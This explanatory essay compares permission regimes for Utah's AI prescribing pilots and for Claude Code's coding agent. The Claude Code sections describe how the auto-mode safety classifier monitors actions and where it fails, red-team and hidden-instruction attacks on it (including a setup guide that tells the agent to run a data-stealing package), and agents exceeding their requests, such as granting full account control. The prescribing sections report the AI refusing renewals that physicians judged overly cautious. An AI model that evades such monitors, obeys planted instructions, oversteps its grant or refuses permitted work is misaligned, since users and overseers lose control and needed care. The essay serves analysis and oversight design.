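Nothing limits the harm from a wrong prescription the way a prepaid card limits what a company can lose on office supplies, so American law leaves prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah began making exceptions for AI in 2026. In January, a company called Doctronic started using AI there to renew patients' prescriptions, and in October the state let another company's AI issue first prescriptions for acne.

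Both exceptions come from the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which Utah's legislature created in 2024. The office can agree with a company and the relevant regulator to waive a rule for a limited time, but it can't rewrite the rule. For prescriptions, that regulator is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors. The Division promises not to treat the company's AI as an unlicensed practitioner as long as the company follows the agreement.

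### Renewals from a fixed list

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is called a draft, but all three parties signed it in October 2025. It lets Doctronic's AI renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

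The agreement lets Doctronic renew prescriptions only for about 190 listed drugs, which include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression but no controlled substances. Doctronic may not use the agreement to offer a service it did not describe in its proposal. A simple program can enforce a drug list like this, just as it can enforce a spending limit.

A patient verifies her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software compares the prescription with her record at Surescripts, a network with data on what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. The AI approves the renewal if the case fits the guidelines and passes it to a physician if the case is complicated or the information conflicts. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that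 an AI produced the renewal and can also refer it to a physician.

Every month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with the AI, and any complaints received. It must also report any harm to a patient that it learns of. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. A doctor can normally demand a hearing before losing her license, but Doctronic has no license, and ending the agreement would only make the ordinary rules apply to it again.

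The doctor's license is also far broader, close to a blanket grant within medicine. A skin specialist may legally renew a heart patient's pills, and only her own judgment, her employer and the fear of a lawsuit discourage her from doing it badly. Utah gives AI companies no such broad permission. Two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, have separate agreements for renewals, each with its own list of drugs.

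### Two ways to count to 250

Doctronic's proposal, which forms Schedule B of the agreement, divides the pilot into three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a Utah physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the AI can send renewals directly to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

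Other accounts differ. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, counts the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10 percent of cases in the second phase, but Schedule B still requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

Schedule B counts patients overall, but the state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve the move to the second phase.

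The change is an improvement. Spread over 190 drugs, 250 renewals average little more than one each, and the most popular drugs would have taken up most of them. The AI could have gained permission to renew blood thinners based on its record with allergy pills, much as a teenager can leave graduated licensing with little practice at night. The new rule still has a weakness, which is that it counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the AI misses a patient's kidney disease, it may repeat the mistake each time, so three renewals for one patient provide less evidence than three for different patients.

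Schedule B also has no pass mark. It lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't state what rate is good enough. The office says it usually uses a numeric agreement rate for clinical pilots, but for Doctronic the standard in Schedule B is in effect whatever the office will accept. Schedule B also provides for regular updates to the AI but doesn't restart the count when the company makes them.

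### The first five months

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions. In May 2026, the state published the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations and asked for more information, such as confirmatory lab results, on the other 9 percent, according to TechTarget. A second physician then looked at the disputed cases. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate for 97 percent of the AI's recommendations. When the AI declined to renew and passed the case on, physicians called 31 percent of its decisions overly cautious.

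Applied to 100 typical requests, these percentages give roughly the following:

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case on, physician agreed that it should | 19 |
| AI passed the case on, physician called this overly cautious | 9 |

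The 97 percent figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A second review of the other 91 percent would probably have produced some new objections.

The second physicians overruled about two thirds of the first physicians' objections, which suggests that the doctors often disagreed. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Comparing the two rates is sensible, since no AI can agree with every doctor when the doctors disagree. The result would be more convincing if an independent organization had employed the doctors.

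Doctronic had cited a much higher figure in its proposal, from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. Its AI's treatment plan matched that of a board-certified clinician in 99.2 percent of cases, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81 percent. Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, who run the company, co-wrote the study. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

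The tasks differ, so the drop from 99.2 to 91 percent does not mean that the AI got worse. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints that patients can describe. Someone renewing a blood-pressure drug may feel fine while her kidneys are failing, and the decision may depend on a blood test she has never mentioned. The study was therefore weak evidence about renewals, and the state was right to require a separate trial.

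The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers what the AI misses without a patient's full medical record. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full record may also show lab results, a pregnancy or a new diagnosis. The memorandum concedes that this information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. The reviewing physicians judged renewals using the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement is poor evidence that nothing important was missing.

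The office still decided not to require full records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or have a free video visit, and record the reason when a patient refuses. About 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office added that busy clinics and pharmacists also often renew prescriptions without a full record, which is a fair comparison but sets a low standard.

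The memorandum is less convincing when it defends the drug list by saying that the list excludes drugs that need routine lab tests. A few pages later, it proposes test requirements for four drugs on the list. Doctronic would need current lab results before releasing three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test on file for a diuretic.

In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

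Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help the 9 patients in 100 who wait for a physician without needing one. But making the AI less cautious would also make its earlier record less relevant, because physicians reviewed a more cautious version. The office said it was in no hurry to make that change.

### Who should grant a medical permission?

The Medical Licensing Board, a panel of doctors and physician assistants that advises the Division, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the drug still works. Without that check, it said, a patient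 may stay on a poor treatment for years. The Board wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before it takes effect.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also reminded the Board that its role was advisory and complained that it had acted outside a public meeting.

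The state's answer was good for the first phase, when a physician could still stop a bad renewal, but weaker for the later phases, because the pilot is meant to test whether physician review can end.

The Board's demand for wider medical review looks better in hindsight. Clinical experts had reviewed the drug list before launch and kept flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticized the inclusion of several drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide and has since done so. It also removed butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills.

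Other groups shared the Board's concerns. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the Board to press for physician oversight, and Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objected to treating renewals as low-risk paperwork. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

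Everyone with a say in these permits has a competing interest or a gap in expertise. Doctors know the most about prescribing, but their profession could lose work to the software. The office must foster innovation as well as protect the public. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the five AI specialists who oversee the renewal program include no doctors. Requiring both the office and the Board to consent to a permission would correct for some of this, but it would also let the profession block its competitors. Utah has chosen a weaker arrangement, in which a working group from the Board now comments on proposals, outside clinicians review them, and the office and the Division decide.

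In a commentary for *JAMA Health Forum*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, viewed the pilot more favorably than the Board did. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarizes her commentary. She thought the pilot deserved serious analysis and had meaningful safeguards, including the phased review and the ban on using patients' data for other purposes. But she found little information about how well the AI performed and no plan for an independent evaluation. She also worried that patients who skip a doctor's visit would miss preventive care. Checking renewals for errors wouldn't reveal this, because a patient can miss a cancer screening even if every renewal is correct.

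The state has since started an independent evaluation, and Mello is now listed in its healthcare advisory group. It has also acted on another of her concerns, that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The agreement left patients' legal remedies in place but did not stop the company from asking patients to give them up. The terms included a statement that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

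Responsibility is also less clear for the physicians. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the office says the licensing standards for these physicians have not changed. But in Doctronic's agreement, the Division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber if she relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. In later phases, the named prescriber may be someone who never saw the case and whose license is not at risk over it, though a patient could still sue.

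Some experts want AI to earn its permission as doctors do. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that the state had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license." He does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The state's slides list a path like the one doctors follow as one of four long-term options. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency," and the Division would enforce the rules afterwards. The other options are AI under a physician's supervision, structured clinical trials, and monitoring throughout an AI system's life.

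An AI with a physician's license would have something like adult status within medicine, and officials would no longer have to approve each task. They have reason to want that, because they were asking the Board for help with about forty new proposals. Scott predicted that any system of separate permissions would create this kind of burden. But residency works for doctors partly because a person who has learned to treat diabetes brings general habits of care to the next specialty. Nobody has shown that AI does the same.

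### After the first term

Doctronic's twelve months began when the parties signed in October 2025, about ten weeks before patients could use the service. In July 2026 the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in the first phase seven months into the program.

The term ended in October 2026. In late November the office's FAQ still listed Doctronic among the renewal pilots and left any continuation up to the office. It showed neither an extension nor a move to the second phase, so it is unclear whether the pilot has continued. State law allows up to two twelve-month extensions, but Doctronic's agreement provides for only one. An expiry date forces the office to decide whether a pilot continues, but patients and pharmacists also need to know the decision.

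### A stricter permit for acne

The newer pilot belongs to Nolla Health. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported its approval on October 5. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face with a phone. The AI then diagnoses her acne and may prescribe a cream or gel from a short list. It may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant, breastfeeding or under 18, or who has severe acne.

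ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages, which are stricter than Doctronic's in most respects:

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Review before a prescription goes out | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 100 patients, with two physicians approving each prescription |
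| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Review of a sample | 5 to 10 percent a month | 10 percent a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Pass mark | None in Schedule B | 95 percent agreement and no serious adverse events |

Diagnosing a new patient is harder than renewing a doctor's prescription, but the wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong decision about a blood thinner. The state has therefore paired the harder task with the safer drugs. As a general rule, it requires more evidence when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo.

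Whether an AI meets a pass mark like Nolla's can also depend on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's AI would have failed a 95 percent standard if only the first physician's opinion counted, but passed if either physician's approval was enough. Nolla's rule is stricter than accepting either physician's approval, because it requires both physicians to approve.

The state seems to have learned from Doctronic's agreement in other ways. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's twelve months begin only when customers can use the service, and Nolla's terms may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. After a severe adverse event, the company must notify the state within 24 hours and return every prescription to physician review. California's DMV similarly left Cruise with only a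 permit for testing with a safety driver.

### What an error-free run proves

Suppose physicians review Doctronic's first 250 cases and find no serious error. If the AI makes such errors at a constant rate *p*, the chance of a clean run of *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3 divided by *n*.

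| Cases with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors at that rate in 10,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But 250 cases without an error can't rule out a rate of one in 100, which would be alarming for heart drugs. An AI that made a serious error once in 1,000 renewals would have a 78 percent chance of making none in 250. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, physicians would need about 30,000 cases without an error.

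The pass mark for agreement is uncertain for the same reason. If physicians agree with Nolla's AI in 95 of its first 100 cases, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be from about 89 to 98 percent. An AI with a long-run rate of 91 percent would have about a one-in-ten chance of reaching 95 in 100 cases.

These calculations also assume that the reviewer catches every serious error. A physician who has approved 200 good renewals in a row may stop looking closely. If reviewers miss half of the serious errors, the upper bound after a clean run of 250 rises from 1.2 to 2.4 percent. Some harm, such as internal bleeding, appears weeks after a decision that looked reasonable, so reviewing the decision alone would not reveal it.

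The later samples cannot make up for a short first phase. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month and makes ten serious errors. A random 10 percent sample would catch one on average and miss all ten about 35 percent of the time. Nolla's extra review of every side effect is valuable because it directs physicians to cases where something has already gone wrong.

Small first stages are still reasonable, because they can reveal gross faults without exposing 30,000 patients to an AI whose faults are still unknown. But it would be a mistake to relax the review of every drug equally after a clean run. With the same number of physician hours, Utah could keep checking every blood-thinner renewal in advance and check only a sample of allergy-pill renewals. It could also add renewals with known errors to the physicians' queue to find out how many they catch.

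## Coding: how Claude Code users grant and check permissions

Programmers who supervise an AI coding agent may stop looking closely, like the physicians who check Utah's AI prescriptions, and they have more to check. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files on its user's computer and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A command can do anything from running a test to deleting a year's work. Before such actions, the agent can show an approval prompt that the user accepts or refuses, and a user may get dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

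### From asking first to acting first

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, describes six ways to run the agent:

| Mode | What the agent normally does without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads project files and runs read-only commands | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletes files in the project folder | The user decides |
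| Plan | Explores the project and writes a plan | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Reads files and edits those in the project folder | A second AI model decides |
| Don't ask | What manual mode allows, plus anything the user approved in advance | The software refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | The user decides about a few, such as deleting the home folder |

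Users can also write standing rules that allow one kind of command, block it, or require the user's approval before it runs. A rule that lets the agent run a project's tests resembles a license for one activity. The rule specifies a command but no model, so it still applies when the user switches models.

Anthropic first offered auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, except in organizations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law, where they still start in manual mode.

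The change reversed the default. In manual mode, most actions need the user's permission unless an exception covers them, much as a minor needs a parent's consent. In auto mode, an action goes ahead unless a rule or the second model stops it, which is closer to an adult's position. The comparison is loose because nobody checks an adult's decisions one by one. An agent in auto mode is more like a learner driver whose instructor can also brake.

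### What auto mode allows, judges and refuses

In auto mode, the software first applies the user's rules. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, except for protected files such as the agent's settings. Nearly every other action goes to a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons at length, which clears most of the false alarms. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to make a bad decision. The files and web pages the agent has read are also withheld, since they may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot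 tell whether the agent looked up the name of a file or job or invented it.

By default, the agent may install software that the project already lists, send its work to the project's own repository, and delete jobs it created earlier in the session. The classifier blocks it from destroying files that existed before the session, changing a live service, disabling a security test, or merging a change that no human has approved. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the classifier detected a mismatch when the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account.

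A user can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. The approval normally covers one action. Under German law, a parent's permission for a job has a broader scope, but the narrower scope suits software better because asking again takes a few seconds.

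Auto mode has one built-in absolute block, on sending code or secrets to outsiders, and organizations can add others. Like a drinking age, these blocks apply regardless of past good behavior. They are weaker than a drinking age, though, because the user can leave auto mode or type the command herself.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. This withdraws the permission automatically, but only until the user approves the next action and auto mode resumes.

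A user can also set a limit in conversation, for instance by writing "don't push". The classifier looks for that message each time it checks an action, so the limit, unlike a written rule, can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space.

### Narrow in name, general in effect

Suppose a programmer gets tired of approving the same Python test script, so she adds a rule that allows every command beginning with "python". Those commands start the Python interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it is given. The agent can now write a script that deletes files or sends passwords to another computer, and run it without asking.

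Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters, which Anthropic considers "essentially equivalent in practice". If all three figures are shares of the same users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost any command. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which turns off almost all checks.

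These figures support the prediction that users tend to widen narrow permissions for convenience. They don't show whether users had tested the agent before giving it more freedom, but interviews suggest that many had grown tired of the prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. A third of the respondents who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

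A single approval can also authorize more than it appears to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not shown what the command would do. One user approved a routine-looking request to run a setup script and thereby authorized all the code in it.

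Auto mode suspends permission rules for interpreters until the user leaves the mode, so those commands go to the classifier. Narrower rules stay in force and can still let a destructive command through, because a rule that matches the start of a command also covers options the user never thought of. Users can avoid relying on these rules by sending every shell command to the classifier, but this slows the agent.

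Restrictions can likewise cover less than their names suggest. A rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push" misses a push that the agent writes in a slightly different form.

### Plans and single actions

In plan mode, the agent describes a whole job before it changes anything, and the user approves the plan or sends it back. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of requests for single actions.

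One possible explanation is that permissions work better for whole tasks than for single commands. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on one line, which gives the user less information than a plan.

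But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A user may press "No, keep planning", the button for refusing a plan, because she prefers a different design. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a poor approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent mentioned risky commands. And most individual commands are harmless, so a 3 percent rejection rate could be about right if users rejected the right commands.

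Plans leave out details. A user may sensibly approve a plan to remove unused files, and the agent may then delete the wrong folder. It is probably best to approve a job's overall purpose and separately limit the few actions that are hard to undo. Claude Code already allows this, because a user who approves a plan can have the agent carry it out in auto mode.

Another option is to set permissions by type of consequence. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

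| How the group granted permission | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 60% |
| Decided only on actions that a model passed to them | 54% |
| Set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data | 40% |

The third group did worst because its members seldom used their rules to allow or forbid actions in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected. Some members of this group joined later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

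The second group's result points to a weakness in automated review that leaves the final decision to the user. The model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved nearly half of them. Claude Code's classifier avoids this by blocking actions without asking the user, at least until blocks accumulate.

### One dangerous command for 1,053 testers

To test whether people reject the commands they should, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked with the agent on a coding project set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did no damage.

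The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, using both human reviewers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

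People might add more on their own projects, because these testers had no files to lose and knew nothing about the project that the classifier did not. A programmer at work may know that a folder named "old" holds the only copy of a customer's data. In Yan's simulation, people who decided on every action stopped 60 percent of those they had not requested. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, more than a third of which described something they had not asked for. The two experiments tested different kinds of action, but the contrast suggests people review better when prompts are few and readable.

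The number of prompts seemed to matter within Anthropic's study as well. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the likely cause of the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had answered fifty prompts may have included more people who click quickly.

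A high blocking rate also doesn't show that a reviewer is good, since one that refused everything would block 100 percent. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, an earlier version of auto mode blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, a result a person could not match just by refusing more often.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also analyzed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to let it analyze their data. A model graded the worst harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 representing damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and judged whether the user had asked for it. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

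These percentages do not show how often harm occurs across all sessions. If the safety system flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto sessions, the flagged sessions would include about six with serious harm in manual mode and seven in auto mode, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic would need to publish the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions for each mode to allow a comparison of their overall rates of harm.

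Users also choose the mode, and some choose manual review for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before the agent sends a colleague comments on code. If many users behave like this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if users review carefully.

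Anthropic's earlier test used 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. The classifier missed about nine of them, or 17 percent. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so the test included mistakes people had already caught.

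In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but overestimated what the user had approved. It might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history, or an earlier approval as permission for the next action. People make this mistake with each other too, which is why courts applying agency law ask what a principal's words gave the agent reason to believe.

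Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent test of auto mode and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17 percent. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk was not. Auto mode failed to stop 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. With those edits left out, the miss rate was still 70 percent. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because they chose hard cases on purpose. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, but most edits to project files still skip it.

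Deliberate attacks are another risk. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, and it improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack Anthropic's models in auto mode through hidden instructions and never succeeded.

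In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still let through 11 percent of the testers' dangerous commands. He wants more independent evidence about hidden instructions. His example is a software package whose ordinary-looking setup guide tells the agent to run a second package, which steals data. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop this, because each step would look like a normal part of the job.

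Nearly all the favorable evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits when customers let its agent work longer. By Anthropic's count, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Robotaxi companies also collect the evidence for their own permits, but they need a regulator's approval, whereas no regulator has to approve a coding agent's default settings.

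### Trust in the agent, whatever the task

Users were giving Claude Code more freedom before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

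Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts less weight on this change, saying that these users "don't intervene much more often". The interruptions are also weak evidence of attention to safety, because users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting can't restore a file that the agent has already deleted.

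Experience gives a user evidence about the agent, mostly about the kind of work she usually gives it, but little evidence about rare disasters. By the same calculation as for Utah's prescriptions, 750 sessions without a disaster would rule out only disaster rates above about one in 250 sessions. People who were unhappy with the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make experienced users look more trusting as a group.

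Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers broadly agreed on giving agents much more freedom for some activities than for others, as they would if they granted permissions by task. They asked developers how independently agents worked on eleven activities, from planning to testing. Developers gave agents a high degree of freedom more often for testing (53 percent) than for planning (34 percent), but differences between activities explained only 2 percent of the variation in the answers, while differences between developers explained 28 percent. The rest may reflect each developer's own preferences for particular activities, or measurement error.

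People who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without looking closely. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts without close review. All of these answers are self-reported, so the true rates of careless approval may be higher.

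This trust resembles an age of majority more than a set of licenses, because much of it depends on the user's general comfort with the agent. A product could counter this by starting each new kind of work under closer supervision, or by giving the agent more autonomy in one skill at a time, based on how often people have to correct it.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do serious harm. A common way to do this is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can work freely but cannot reach the rest of the computer or the internet. This limits the possible damage without requiring anyone to judge each action. Anthropic has reported that using a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84 percent.

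A sandbox takes effort to maintain because someone has to configure access for each new tool. It also can't contain work meant to affect the outside world, such as repairing a live database or emailing a customer. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. Programmers are more likely to read these approval prompts if they see three a day instead of a hundred.

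## Promotion by skill: the Digital Apprentice and related proposals

Programmers who trust a coding agent often trust it with work they have never seen it do. *The Digital Apprentice*, a June 2026 paper by Travis Weber and Rohit Taneja of the company Pheo, proposes that an agent earn autonomy separately for each skill. A shop's agent might answer questions about late parcels on its own while a person still checks every refund it suggests. Promotion in a skill depends on how often people have had to correct the agent's work in it, and on a person's explicit consent.

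### Four states for each skill

At any time, each skill is in one of these states:

| State | What the agent may do | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Study how people do the work, without producing anything | Goes over the agent's inferences with it |
| Sandbox | Write drafts that stay isolated | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Produce work intended for use | Approves each piece before it has any outside effect |
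| Autonomous | Do the work independently while software monitors it | Steps in only for exceptions |

After a set number of sessions, a skill needs only a person's authorization to leave the first state. That state has a downside for other people, because the agent may be studying recordings of coaching sessions or medical visits. Weber and Taneja say the company must establish a lawful basis for studying them before the agent begins.

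### When a skill moves up

For the later promotions, the company divides the agent's outputs for one skill into groups of equal size, called windows. The correction rate of a window *W* is the share of its outputs that a person had to correct:

*ρ*(*W*) = (number of outputs corrected) / (number of outputs in *W*)

A skill moves up one state if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Improvement:** the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, or *ρ*<sub>*t*</sub> < *ρ*<sub>*t*−3</sub>.
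- **Few corrections:** the rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling *τ*, or *ρ*<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ *τ*.
- **Quality:** if the company has a validated scoring tool, a required share of the outputs reaches a minimum score.
- **Consent:** a person authorizes the promotion, and the system records it.

The system demotes a skill without anyone's consent when the skill's correction rate rises above a separate limit or when the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. To move back up, the skill must meet every condition again, with new consent.

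Suppose the shop uses windows of 50 replies about parcels and a ceiling of 5 percent, and has no scoring tool:

| Window | Replies corrected | Correction rate | Lower than three windows earlier? | At or below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | Nothing to compare | No |
| 2 | 7 | 14% | Nothing to compare | No |
| 3 | 4 | 8% | Nothing to compare | No |
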